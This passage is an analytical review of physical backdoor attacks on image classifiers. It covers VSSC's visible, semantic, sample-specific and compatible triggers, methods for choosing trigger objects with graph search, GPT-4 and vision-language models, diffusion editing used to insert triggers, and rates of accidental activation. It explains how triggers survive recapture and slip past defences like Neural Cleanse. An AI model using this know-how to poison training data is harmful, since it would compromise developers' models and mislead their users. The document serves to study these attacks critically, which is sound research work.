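A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from a small sample. The method used to calculate it would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. The interval is about 88% to 99.6% for 41 out of 42, about 79% to 98% for 28 out of 30, and 0% to about 8% for BadNets' zero out of 42.

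The gap between VSSC and BadNets is therefore far too large to be due to chance. But the intervals account only for random variation in which pictures were sampled. They don't account for using one model of phone at one distance, so the uncertainty for other cameras is larger. Wang and colleagues also photographed the flower prints in different light and from other distances and angles, and report that the attack still worked.

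The main test was repeated with 10% poisoning and with a second network, VGG19-BN. Across all the combinations, VSSC's ASR was between 90% and 100%, while BadNets never exceeded 10%. VSSC's clean accuracies in these extra tests probably don't come from recaptured pictures, so they can't be compared with those of the other attacks. They are not multiples of 1/42 or 1/30, and four of the six exactly match its results on the ordinary digital test images.

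The choice of competitors is a bigger problem than the sample size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the other attacks were not designed to withstand distortion. They took their printing procedure from *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, which had already shown that a strengthened BadNets patch survives that procedure, but they compared VSSC with the ordinary patch instead. Their training included random crops and flips, which varied the patch's position and size, but it did not include tilting, fading or blurring. The results show that VSSC survives recapture and that standard attacks don't, but they leave open whether a flower is better than a patch trained for the same conditions.

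More recent studies have made parts of the comparison fairer. Li and colleagues put every attack through the same compressor and showed that a faint trigger can survive if its designer plans for compression, but they didn't test object triggers. *BadCLIP++* (2026) compared several backdoor methods more evenly in a physical test. The team printed the triggers as stickers, put them on more than ten kinds of object, including fruit, dishes and food packaging, and photographed them at different angles and distances and in different light. Some stickers were bent or partly covered. A similar test comparing real flowers with patches trained on altered copies would show how much of VSSC's advantage comes from using an object.

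## What do visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible mean, and why combine them?

A large red flower used as a trigger survives blur and compression, but people can see it. Wang and colleagues try to make the flower unremarkable rather than invisible. Their VSSC trigger combines four properties, each of which serves at least one of the attacker's goals.

### The four properties

A trigger is visible if it changes the picture enough for a person to notice. The black-and-white grid that Wang and colleagues used for BadNets is visible, while SSBA's faint noise is not. They want triggers to be visible because image processing is less likely to destroy a large change.

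A trigger is semantic if it is a recognisable kind of thing, such as a red flower, rather than a pattern such as a black-and-white grid. Semantic triggers are useful because they have real-world counterparts. An attacker can train a network on computer-generated flowers and later put a real flower in front of the camera.

A trigger is sample-specific if its appearance differs from image to image. VSSC's flowers vary in shape, size and position, whereas BadNets puts the same grid in the same place every time. Wang and colleagues expect this variation to make the backdoor more robust to changes in light, angle and distance, and harder to detect because no single pattern repeats across the poisoned images.

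A trigger is compatible if it looks natural among the other contents of the image, which helps it go unnoticed. A harness is compatible with a dog, but a red flower can look out of place in a picture of a vehicle. Compatibility depends on the image as well as the object, so the same flower can be compatible with one dataset but not another.

The semantic and compatible properties are together meant to make up for the trigger's visibility, since a person who sees a flower beside a dog has little reason to suspect the flower. Wang and colleagues don't link the attack's effectiveness to any of the four properties, because it also depends on the poisoning ratio, the dataset and the training method.

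The table shows how they classify six attacks. Compatibility doesn't apply to triggers that people can't see.

| Attack | Visible | Semantic | Sample-specific | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Blended | No | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| SSBA | No | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Input-Aware | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| WaNet | No | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| VSSC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

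Blended counts as semantic because it uses a picture of a cartoon character. But nobody could place a faint cartoon over an entire real scene, so a semantic trigger doesn't always have a usable real-world counterpart.

VSSC is the only attack in the table with all four properties, but the table leaves out attacks that use photographs of real objects. The sunglasses and bandanas in Wenger and colleagues' face study would also qualify, because they are visible, familiar objects that look natural on a face and slightly different in every photograph. Wang and colleagues also mention earlier attacks that used pictures already in the dataset, such as cars with racing stripes. They object that photographing objects takes too much work and that existing datasets contain too few suitable pictures. VSSC mainly adds a way to produce such triggers automatically.

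### How SSBA, Input-Aware and WaNet produce their triggers

SSBA uses a neural network called an encoder to hide a short text, such as the name of the target class, in each image as faint noise. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder together with a second network that had to recover the text. The noise depends on the image, even when the text is the same.

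Input-Aware uses a network that generates a pattern for each image alone. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained this generator and the classifier together, so their attacker controls the whole training process. They also trained the classifier to ignore any pattern made for a different image. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.3% with the matching pattern, and the classifier gave the correct class 88.2% of the time with a pattern made for another image.

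*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each poisoned image slightly according to a warping field, a map of how far to shift each part of the picture. It uses the same field for every poisoned image, in training and in testing, so the pixel changes differ only because the images themselves differ.

Whether WaNet is sample-specific therefore depends on what counts as the trigger. Li, Li and colleagues define the term formally. Write *G*(*x*) for the poisoned version of image *x*, and *T*(*G*(*x*)) for the trigger it contains. An attack is sample-specific if

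*T*(*G*(*x*ᵢ)) ≠ *T*(*G*(*x*ⱼ)) for every pair of different images *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ.

WaNet generally meets this condition if *T* is the change in the pixels, *G*(*x*) − *x*, but fails it for every pair if *T* is the warping field.

### Two meanings of "sample-specific"

The definition of "sample-specific" requires triggers to differ between images but doesn't specify how, so it covers both SSBA's noise and VSSC's flowers. SSBA's noise is a hidden code that the attacker needs software to compute for each image. VSSC's flowers differ only as one red flower differs from another, and the attacker can use any red flower without computing anything.

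A physical attacker needs a trigger that works in many scenes, but Input-Aware is designed so that each pattern works on only one image. With a reusable object, other people can activate the backdoor by accident, as they did with the bandana backdoor in Wenger and colleagues' study, whereas a computed code is very unlikely to appear by chance.

The claim that variation makes detection harder comes from work on computed codes. Li, Li and colleagues point out that many defences rely on all poisoned images sharing one trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign any image to a particular class. If every poisoned image has its own code, there may be no such pattern to find. Abbasi and colleagues report that many older defences work against reusable patches but are less effective against sample-specific triggers.

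That evidence may not apply to flowers. Two red flowers have different pixels but similar colours and shapes, so a defender can still look for an object that keeps appearing in images with the same label.

It is also unclear how much the flowers vary, because Wang and colleagues report no measure of their diversity. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), which also uses a generative model to insert triggers, measures trigger diversity with LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, and uses a threshold of 0.15.

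### Memorising a pattern or recognising an object

Dao and colleagues give a reason why natural variation should matter for real objects. In a dirty-label attack, the trigger is the best predictor of the wrong labels. A fixed digital trigger is identical in every poisoned image, so the network can memorise that exact pattern, and the backdoor works as long as the attacker adds it again.

A real tennis ball's apparent size, position and lighting vary from photo to photo, so the network must generalise from the training examples to versions it hasn't seen.

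Dao and colleagues' experiments can be used to test this argument. They trained some networks on mislabelled images with a picture of the object pasted in, and others on mislabelled photographs of the real object. They tested both on real photographs. The table gives the ASR when they retrained only the final layer and when they retrained the whole network.

| Object | Final layer, pasted picture | Final layer, real photographs | Whole network, pasted picture | Whole network, real photographs |
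|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 72.7% | 99.3% | 17.3% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | 85.7% | 99.7% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 72.6% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 73.0% |
| Phone | 35.0% | 77.9% | 1.2% | 56.4% |

Real photographs worked better than pasted pictures every time, and the gap was wider when the whole network was retrained. This is probably because a network with most of its weights fixed must rely on its existing general features, while full retraining lets it adapt to the details of the pasted picture. Dao and colleagues pasted the ball and the phone in random positions, so varying the position alone was not enough to match real photographs.

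The comparison somewhat favours the real photographs. They probably shared rooms and cameras with the test photographs, and the test set included all the photographs with triggers, even those available for poisoning. But only 27 of the several hundred tennis-ball photographs were poisoned, too few to explain a gap of 46 percentage points.

A classifier trained on a fixed digital trigger doesn't always just memorise it, however. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one specially designed digital trigger and tested it on variants not used in training. Variants from a generator trained to match the original trigger's internal features in a separate network had an ASR of 97.1%. Random variants of the same general form reached 75.0%, which rose to 93.5% when the researchers kept only those with similar features. Unrelated variants reached 10.1%, about chance for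 ten classes. Most other attacks they tested lost more of their success on unseen variants.

These results suggest that a new version of a trigger works when the network represents it much like the version in the training data, even if the pixels differ. That would explain how a real flower can activate a backdoor trained on generated ones.

Generalising seems to be harder than memorising, which may make the attack somewhat less effective. In Wang and colleagues' digital test on dogs, with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, the flower had a slightly lower ASR than the fixed BadNets grid, and the harness's ASR was lower still, at 89.7%.

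### Does a trigger need all four properties?

Wang and colleagues' main comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one property, because VSSC differs from every other attack in the table in at least two. The closest, Input-Aware, is neither semantic nor compatible.

The BadNets and Input-Aware triggers differ in only one of the four properties. Both are visible and meaningless, but only Input-Aware's varies from image to image. Both attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on recaptured dog pictures with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, so computed variation didn't help there. This is weak evidence because the two attacks also train the classifier differently.

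The evidence is better for variation that imitates what a camera does. The random flipping and shrinking that made a meaningless patch robust in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* also raised the Blended attack's ASR on shrunken test images from 1.8% to 98.7% with a VGG-19 network. A trigger can therefore gain robustness from variation without being semantic or compatible.

Wang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of variation in a test on faces. For one attack, they photographed a pair of green glasses and pasted the cut-out onto training faces. For VSSC, they used a generative model to draw green glasses on each face. Both triggers are visible and semantic, and both belong on a face. Both had an ASR of 91% in the digital test. With real glasses, the ASR fell to 63% for the pasted version and 81% for the generated one, even though the cut-out showed the same pair used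 in the real-object test.

The gap could be more important than it looks. Two other attacks in the digital face test scored only about 49%, so a score near 50% may mean a trigger has almost no effect. But the generated glasses probably also had more realistic edges and shadows, so the test doesn't separate the effect of variation from that of realism. It also used only 50 photographs with each trigger.

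Other results cast doubt on whether every property is necessary for its stated goal:

- **Visible:** Nguyen and Tran photographed WaNet images on a screen and report an ASR near 100%, although people can barely see the warping. Wang and colleagues had much less success with WaNet on printed pictures, so the result may depend on the setup.
- **Semantic:** Wang and colleagues stuck a paper chessboard pattern on volunteers' faces and measured an ASR of 69%. A meaningless pattern can therefore have a real-world counterpart, though a conspicuous one.
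- **Compatible:** When Wang and colleagues added red flowers to pictures of both animals and vehicles, the ASR was high for both. The backdoor doesn't seem to need a compatible trigger to activate, so the benefit is probably limited to stealth. Their human inspection study compared complete attacks and can't show how much of the stealth comes from compatibility.

A proper test would start with one set of poisoned flower images and change one property at a time. Researchers could fade the flowers to test visibility, or replace them with meaningless shapes of the same colours, sizes and positions to test the semantic property. They could copy one flower into every image at a fixed size and position to test sample-specificity, and move the original flowers to places where they look wrong to test compatibility. The network, poisoning ratio and training method would stay the same, and each version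 would need a camera test and a human inspection.

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) ran a systematic study of this kind in *SoK*, covering trigger size, position, colour and poisoning rate. No later study appears to have done the same for VSSC's four properties.

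## How is the trigger object chosen?

In the first studies of physical triggers, researchers chose the objects by hand. This works for ten faces but is slow for a large dataset with many kinds of scene. In *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, Yang, La and colleagues (2023) calculate that poisoning 5% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images would take 65,000 pictures containing the trigger.

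A trigger object has to look natural in most pictures without being so common that it often activates the backdoor by accident. These requirements conflict because the objects that look natural in a scene are usually the ones people often see there. Researchers have automated the choice in three ways, each of which handles the conflict differently.

### Objects that are already in the pictures

Many photographs already contain an object that could serve as a trigger, such as the jeans worn by a husky's owner. An attacker who relabels enough pictures that show jeans can make jeans the trigger without taking or editing any photographs. *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to search large public datasets for such objects.

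The search needs a multi-label dataset, which lists all the objects in each picture instead of just the main one. Open Images lists an average of 9.8 objects per picture. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so the researchers used extra labels that another neural network produced, for an average of 2.9 per picture.

They then treated the dataset as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a kind of object. Write *A*ᵢⱼ for the number of pictures that contain both object *i* and object *j*; this is the weight of the line between them. The simplest score for a possible trigger *i* is

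*c*ᵢ = sum of *A*ᵢₖ over all other objects *k*.

The score is high for an object that often appears with many others. The researchers also tried scores that use more of the graph, such as how often an object lies on the shortest route between two others. All the scores gave largely the same candidates.

The attacker next chooses which classes to poison. Suppose the trigger is jeans, and both jeans and helmets often appear with motorcycles. If the attacker relabels motorcycle pictures containing jeans as the target class, many of those pictures will also contain a helmet, and the network may associate helmets with the target class. The method therefore looks for a large group of classes that all appear with the trigger but rarely with each other.

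A usable trigger needed at least five such classes, each with at least 200 ordinary pictures and 50 that contained the trigger. The researchers also rejected candidates such as "human hand" and "woman", because people appear in so many photographs that they would often activate the backdoor by accident. One score left 15 candidates in ImageNet, including jeans, doormats, buckets and pillows, and four in Open Images: wheels, chairs, glasses and jeans. Every score also put "website" on the ImageNet list, although a website would be hard to carry into a scene.

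The table shows how well the backdoors worked with ten classes and 20% poisoning. The "unfiltered" column covers classes that appear with the trigger, whether or not they also appear with each other.

| Dataset and measure | No backdoor | Unfiltered classes | Classes that rarely appear together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images, clean accuracy | 79% | 58% | 72% |
| Open Images, ASR | 0% | 63% | 68% |
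| ImageNet, clean accuracy | 81% | 59% | 70% |
| ImageNet, ASR | 0% | 71% | 58% |

Filtering the classes improved both clean accuracy and ASR on Open Images. On ImageNet it raised clean accuracy but lowered the ASR, although the ASR figures there vary by 8 to 10 points either way. Even with filtering, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 7 points on one dataset and 11 on the other, which a developer with a comparable clean model would notice.

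Wenger and colleagues are generous in calling these models "behaviorally equivalent" to models trained on hand-made datasets. At the same poisoning ratio, the emoji sticker from the 2020 study had an ASR of 84% and a clean accuracy of 89%. They point out, fairly, that the sticker was bright and always looked the same, while jeans and chairs vary a lot.

The method also suits a researcher better than an attacker, because it picks the classes to fit the trigger, and an attacker who contributes to an existing dataset can't remove the classes that don't fit. The researchers partly addressed this by adding ten unpoisoned classes to the ten that could be poisoned using jeans as the trigger. The ASR was 63% on Open Images and 58% on ImageNet, but they first had to remove pictures from the new classes that also showed objects from the poisoned classes.

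### Objects that a language model proposes

Wang and colleagues choose an object to fit the classes. In the first of two stages, they give GPT-4 the class names and ask for ordinary objects that would look natural with every class. For FOOD-11, whose classes include bread, soup and seafood, this produced 14 objects.

The language model sees only the names, so it can't tell whether an object will look right in the actual pictures. The second stage tests this with trial insertions. An image generator adds each proposed object to a sample of pictures, and a vision-language model (VLM) checks whether the object is there and fits the scene. The insertion success rate is

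ISR = (number of trial images the check accepts) / (number of trial images).

Wang and colleagues kept objects with an ISR above 0.5. Only four of the 14 passed.

| Object | ISR | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 0.86 | Yes |
| Strawberry | 0.68 | Yes |
| Herbs | 0.62 | Yes |
| Blueberry | 0.62 | Yes |
| Red pepper | 0.38 | No |
| Candle | 0.33 | No |
| Leaf | 0.29 | No |
| Mint | 0.29 | No |
| Bowl | 0.24 | No |
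| Lemon slice | 0.19 | No |
| Flower | 0.19 | No |
| Napkin | 0.14 | No |
| Pink berries | 0.14 | No |
| Ice cubes | 0.05 | No |

The low score for bowls shows why the second stage matters. Bowls go very well with food, but the generator rarely added one convincingly, perhaps because many of the pictures already showed a dish. When Wang and colleagues still used the bowl as a trigger, and a food bag for the dog pictures, the ASR was much lower than with objects that had passed, partly because fewer poisoned images than planned reached the training set.

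The ISR depends on the image generator as well as the object. These scores come from a 2023 editing method. Wang and colleagues expect better generators to make more objects usable, so a defender can't assume the ten rejected objects are safe.

The scores may also be less precise than they look. Wang and colleagues report sampling 15 pictures from each of the 11 classes, or 165 in all. But 13 of the 14 scores are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, which would be unlikely with 165 pictures and suggests that each object had only about 21 trials. If so, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.79 for herbs and 0.21 to 0.59 for red pepper. Both intervals include the threshold of 0.5, so a second round of trials could have reversed the two results. Nuts and ice cubes would still be clearly on opposite sides of the threshold.

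Above the threshold, a higher ISR doesn't seem to guarantee a better trigger. Nuts had a much higher ISR than strawberries, but with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, real nuts had an ASR of 60% and real strawberries 62%. Two objects are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no strong reason to expect ASR to rise with ISR. The ISR measures how easily software can draw an object, which has little to do with how reliably a network will recognise a real one.

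### Objects suggested by the pictures themselves

Yang and colleagues argue that using a language model to choose objects from class names ignores the background. A book looks natural next to a cat in a living room, but not in a picture of open water. They instead prompt LLaVA, a vision-language model, for objects that would suit each training picture, and count how often each object appears in its answers for each class. VSSC's trial insertions also test whether an object suits the background, but only for candidates from the language model.

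Yang and colleagues call the resulting percentage the object's compatibility and divide it into three bands:

| Compatibility | What they expect |
|---|---|
| Over 50% | The object appears with the subject so often that it would keep activating the backdoor |
| 10% to 50% | The object is a common sight with the subject, but not a constant one |
| Under 10% | The object rarely appears with the subject, so a dataset full of such pictures would look unnatural |

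They recommend the middle band because it avoids both problems. Of the three methods, only theirs sets an upper limit on how common the trigger should be. The graph search favors common objects, except for the human-related ones that the researchers removed by hand, and VSSC uses a language model to find objects that go naturally with the classes.

However, accidental activation depends on how often the object is already in the pictures, while the percentages measure how often the VLM suggested it as an addition that would look good. The two can differ a lot, since a VLM may suggest a lamp for half the pictures of chairs precisely because those pictures don't have one. Counting the objects already in the pictures, as the graph search does, would be a better basis for the upper limit.

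Yang and colleagues tested their method on five ImageNet classes: dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs. They chose "book" because it was the only object among the top five suggestions for every class and it fell in the middle band. They also picked a tennis ball by hand for comparison.

The tennis ball worked better than the book. With 10% poisoning and software-edited training pictures, the ASR on real photographs was 82% for the tennis ball and 71% for the book. Yang and colleagues think this is because tennis balls all look much the same, while books differ in colour and thickness. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the software tended to put books in the background and the two objects were tested on different sets of photographs. But the explanation is plausible, and none of the three methods scores how much examples of an object look alike.

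Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging the suggestions. Yang and colleagues list "blanket" and "pillow" as illogical suggestions for dogs on the grounds that dogs don't naturally appear with them, though many pet dogs do.

Nobody appears to have compared the three methods on the same dataset, so it isn't clear which finds the best triggers. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) notes that semantic backdoors have been studied less than other kinds.

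### How often would the backdoor activate by accident?

A simple calculation shows why the trigger should be uncommon. Let *f* be the share of ordinary images that happen to contain the object, and *a* the probability that the object activates the backdoor when it is there. The share of ordinary images that the backdoor misclassifies is then about

*f* × *a*.

This slightly overstates the number of new errors, because some of the images belong to the target class and the network would have misclassified others anyway.

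For example, the red flower activated the backdoor in 65% of real photographs at 5% poisoning, so *a* is 0.65. VSSC's dog dataset has 750 test pictures.

| Ordinary images with a red flower (*f*) | Misclassified by accident | Expected number in 750 test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | About 49 |
| 1% | 0.65% | About 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.065% | 0 or 1 |

A developer would probably notice 49 extra errors, but not five. A network with a clean accuracy of 89% already gets about 80 of the 750 pictures wrong, and that number can vary by about 16 either way depending on which pictures happen to be in the test set.

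A test set that rarely contains the object can therefore hide a backdoor that causes many errors later. Suppose a developer tests a dog-breed app mostly on indoor pictures, 1% of which contain a red flower. In spring, people use the app in parks and gardens, and the share rises to 10%. The backdoor then causes errors ten times as often as it did in the test, even though nobody is attacking the app.

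The calculation also has to include objects that resemble the trigger. If red flowers are in 1% of pictures, and another 10% contain something similar that activates the backdoor half the time, the total is 0.65% + 5%, or 5.65%, and the similar objects cause most of the errors.

An attacker can reduce accidental activations with extra training data. For the bandana backdoor in their 2020 face study, Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of their volunteers in five other bandanas, which trained the network not to treat every bandana as the trigger. Accidental activations became much less frequent but didn't stop. The method also requires more photographs and more control over the training set.

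Ordinary training pictures can have the same effect without any effort by the attacker, as the volunteers' eyeglasses did in that study, so *f* and *a* aren't independent. For example, an attacker might add a red flower to 500 of the 10,000 dog pictures in a training set and label them "Maltese". If 1% of the other 9,500 pictures also contain a red flower, that adds 95 pictures, nearly all with other labels. About 84% of the pictures with flowers are then poisoned, and the flower is a strong clue to the "Maltese" label. If the share is 10%, there are 950 such pictures, and only about a third of the pictures with flowers are poisoned, so the flower is a much weaker clue.

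A common object is a poor trigger because it activates the backdoor by accident and can make the backdoor harder to learn. This also means that 6.5% is probably too high for a dataset in which flowers are common from the start. The garden example is more worrying because the flowers are rare in training and become common only once the classifier is in use.

Some newer studies of other kinds of model directly measure how often a backdoor activates by accident. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) used a mismatch between text and picture as its trigger, such as text that calls a white curtain red. It also tested pictures with correct text, such as a red bus described as red. Backdoors triggered by mismatched objects generally activated in fewer than 0.5% of these harmless cases.

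Such a low rate isn't automatic, though. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used the meaning of a written request as the trigger for a backdoor in image generators. Requests with only part of that meaning activated the backdoor 78% of the time in one generator and 81% in another. Training the generators not to respond to such partial matches cut the rates to 3% and 6%. Neither study used objects in photographs, so their figures don't apply to flowers or books, but the same kind of test would work. A developer could collect ordinary pictures that contain a particular object and check whether the classifier's errors on them cluster in one class. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have to repeat this for many common objects.

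### When no object suits every class

All three methods have trouble when the classes have little in common, because few objects look natural with, for example, both a bullfrog and an airliner. Wang and colleagues examined this using ten ImageNet classes, six of them animals (including gazelle, bullfrog and Egyptian cat) and four of them vehicles (airliner, convertible, speedboat and tow truck).

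One of the two workarounds Wang and colleagues tried was to add a red flower to the pictures in every class. This worked for both groups, but some of the vehicle pictures looked unrealistic. They explain that image generators learn from pictures in which vehicles and red flowers rarely appear together. This workaround lets the attacker keep the whole range of classes but makes the attack somewhat less stealthy.

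The other was to choose an object that suited most of the classes and poison only those. They added a harness (also called a collar) to the animals and left the vehicles unpoisoned. The ASR was high for the animals, but the attacker could no longer reliably make the network misclassify a tow truck. The graph search makes a similar compromise by leaving unsuitable classes out of the dataset altogether.

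The harness looks natural on a dog because many dogs wear one, but this also makes accidental activation more likely. At a 5% poisoning rate, real harnesses activated VSSC's dog-breed backdoor 61% of the time. If one in five pictures uploaded to an app showed a dog in a harness, the backdoor would misclassify about 12% of all uploads. A red flower would cause fewer accidental activations, but it would look much stranger on a speedboat than a harness does on a dog.

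## How do generative models add the object, and how is the result checked?

An attacker who has chosen an object needs training pictures that contain it. Photographing hundreds of dogs next to a red flower would be slow, so recent studies add the object with software. This only helps in a physical attack if a backdoor learned from artificial pictures also responds to the real object.

Wenger and colleagues tested this in their face study with the simplest method, cutting and pasting. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background and pasted the cut-outs onto ordinary photographs of their volunteers. They trained networks at poisoning ratios of up to 40%, then tested them on faces with the pasted accessories and on photographs of people wearing the real ones. The attack success rate (ASR) for the real accessories closely followed the rate for the pasted ones, and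 both were high.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that pasted triggers can stand in for real ones, but their test was easy because the cut-outs showed the same accessories that the volunteers wore, and both accessories always sit in the same place on a face. Dao and colleagues got much worse results from pasted sunglasses, especially when they retrained the whole network.

### What pasting leaves out

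A pasted flower keeps the lighting of its original photo, so it can be bright on the left in a scene lit from the right, and it casts no shadow on the floor. Its size depends on the person or program pasting it, not on its distance from the camera. It lies on top of everything else, whereas a dog's paw might partly hide a real flower. Every copy also shows the same flower from the same side, often with an unnaturally sharp edge.

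Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) measured how much some of these flaws matter in *Cut, Paste and Learn*. Their aim was to train an object detector, a program that finds and labels the objects in a picture, without photographing every object in every kitchen, rather than to study backdoors. They pasted pictures of groceries onto indoor scenes, trained the detector on the results and tested it on real kitchen photographs. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects in the right places.

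| Training pictures | Score on real photographs |
|---|---|
| All variations included | 73.7 |
| No objects cut off by the picture's edge | 71.8 |
| No rotation within the picture | 69.7 |
| No views from unusual angles | 68.3 |
| No blending of the pasted edges | 65.9 |
| No objects partly hidden by others | 63.1 |

Hidden objects and edge blending made the most difference. Without blending, the detector relied too much on the seam around a pasted object and too little on the object itself. One blending method used alone lowered the score further, to 58.4, probably because it left its own recognisable trace. The best approach was to make several copies of each scene that differed only in the blending, so the seam no longer helped the detector.

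The detector did well even though the lighting in these pictures was often wrong. Dwibedi and colleagues therefore argue that the area immediately around an object matters more than the realism of the whole scene. That may not hold for every kind of network, but it suggests that a seam around the object is a bigger problem for an attacker than a missing shadow.

A seam is also easy to overlook in a backdoor study. If the network learns the seam as its trigger, the attack success rate will still be high in digital tests, because the test pictures have seams too. The problem shows up only in a test with a real flower, which has no seam to trigger the backdoor.

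### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a picture, add random noise to it and have a neural network estimate the noise. Write *x*₀ for the original picture, ε for the noise and *a* for a number between 0 and 1. The noisy picture is

*x* = √*a* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · ε.

When *a* is close to 1, the picture is almost clean. When *a* is 0.25, the original has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87, so only large shapes are still visible. When *a* is 0, only noise is left. Training gives the network pictures at every noise level, each with a text description, and reduces the average squared error of its estimates.

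To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. The text description guides every estimate, so large shapes that fit the text appear early and fine details later. To save computing time, most systems do this on a version of the picture compressed by an encoder, and a decoder then turns the result back into pixels.

An editing program has to add a flower to a photograph of a dog without replacing the dog. One way is to work out the noise from which the model would have generated the photograph, then generate an image from that noise using a description that includes a flower. The noise already contains the original layout, so most of the scene stays the same. Another way is to train the model on many examples that each contain a picture, an instruction and the picture after the change. A third is to confine the changes to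 one region. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* used this approach to add triggers to road scenes, but found that it could still distort lane markings next to the region.

Whichever method is used, the program creates the object and its surroundings together. It has learned from huge numbers of photographs how flowers usually look on grass or on a table, so the new flower tends to have a plausible size, place and shadow. Each picture also gets a different flower. These are advantages over pasting, but the method doesn't guarantee them.

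### Editing a photograph or generating a whole picture

Wang and colleagues make their VSSC triggers by editing existing photographs. When they add a flower to a photo of a dog in a room, for example, the dog, its breed and the room come from the original, and only the flower is supposed to be new. They used different editors for classification, object detection and faces, since the attack doesn't depend on any particular editor.

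Yang and colleagues tried both editing existing pictures and generating new ones. They recommend editing when the attacker has the dataset, and generation when the attacker knows only the class names. With generation, the attacker could build an entire dataset and publish it to attract developers. Yang and colleagues think this would work best in fields such as medicine, where real pictures are scarce and developers might welcome a free dataset.

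Because a generated picture is built around a description that mentions the trigger, the object tends to be larger and further forward than in an edited picture. The generated pictures also scored higher on an automatic measure of human preference, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that they would arouse less suspicion.

However, networks trained on generated pictures were much worse at recognising real things. The table shows clean accuracy at 10% poisoning on the study's standard test pictures and on 332 new photographs of real dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs.

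| Trigger and method | Standard test pictures | New real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, edited | 95% | 79% |
| Tennis ball, generated | 99.6% | 58% |
| Book, edited | 93% | 79% |
| Book, generated | 99.8% | 61% |

The near-perfect scores in the middle column suggest that the standard test pictures for the generated datasets were also generated. If so, a developer who relied on those pictures would think the classifier was excellent. Testing it on a few dozen phone photographs would show that something was wrong with the dataset, though not necessarily that it contained a backdoor. Editing avoids most of this problem because the unpoisoned pictures remain ordinary photographs.

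### Do better editors make better triggers?

Wang and colleagues compared pasting the object into images with adding it using two diffusion editors, InstructPix2Pix and Null-text Inversion. They tested the resulting backdoors on real objects. Pasting gave the lowest attack success rate and Null-text Inversion the highest. Wang and colleagues call InstructPix2Pix outdated and conclude that the attack will improve as image generators do.

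The ranking fits the other evidence on pasting, but it is weak evidence about progress over time, because both editors were presented at the same computer vision conference in 2023 and they work differently. InstructPix2Pix learned from examples of edits, while Null-text Inversion works backwards from the photograph. The methods may also have produced flowers of different sizes, and size alone could affect the ASR. The paper's text gives the order of the three methods but not the size of the gaps.

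Image editors have improved a lot since 2023, so the conclusion may well be right, but no later study appears to have repeated the comparison with current editors and a real object.

### Traces that could become the trigger

Diffusion editing removes the obvious seam but can leave a fainter trace over the whole picture. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, traced it to the encoder and decoder, which compress and reconstruct the picture. Compression discards the random noise that a camera sensor adds, so the decoder returns a slightly smoother picture, even in areas the edit was meant to leave alone. The encoder and decoder accounted for 97% of the change in the background's mix of coarse and fine detail.

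Nebioglu and colleagues found that most programs for detecting AI-edited pictures relied on this trace. When they removed it by restoring the original pixels outside the edited area, the accuracy of two commercial programs fell from over 90% to about 55%. People could notice the trace too but relied on it less, and their accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.2%. One program labelled 91% of real photographs as fake when they had only passed through the encoder and decoder. Replacing all the generated content with real content changed its answers by only about one percentage point.

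A backdoored classifier could take the same shortcut. If the attacker edits only the poisoned pictures, the trace appears in all of them and in none of the clean ones, so it predicts the target class as well as the flower does. The digital test doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the flower or the trace, because its flower pictures were also edited and contain both.

The recapture results make it unlikely that the trace is the whole trigger in VSSC, but the trace could explain part of the gap between the digital and real-object results. A simple control would be to run ordinary pictures through the editor without adding an object. If the classifier then chose the target class unusually often, the trace would be part of the trigger. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues appear to report this control.

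Yang and colleagues found flaws that are easier to see, including pictures in which the trigger or even the main subject was missing. Newer tools still leave visible marks. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed parts of objects from photographs, using a recent generative editor for 64% of them and a manual eraser for the rest. Annotators rated visible editing flaws on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the edited pictures an average of 2.8 and the originals 1.4. Removing a part is a different task from adding a flower, but both require the software to fill in a convincing background.

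### Two ways to check the pictures automatically

Image-editing models sometimes fail to add the object. If a model adds no flower to a picture of a beagle and the attacker still labels it "Maltese", the network can't learn from that picture to link flowers with the label. The mislabelled picture can also lower accuracy on clean images and reveal the attack.

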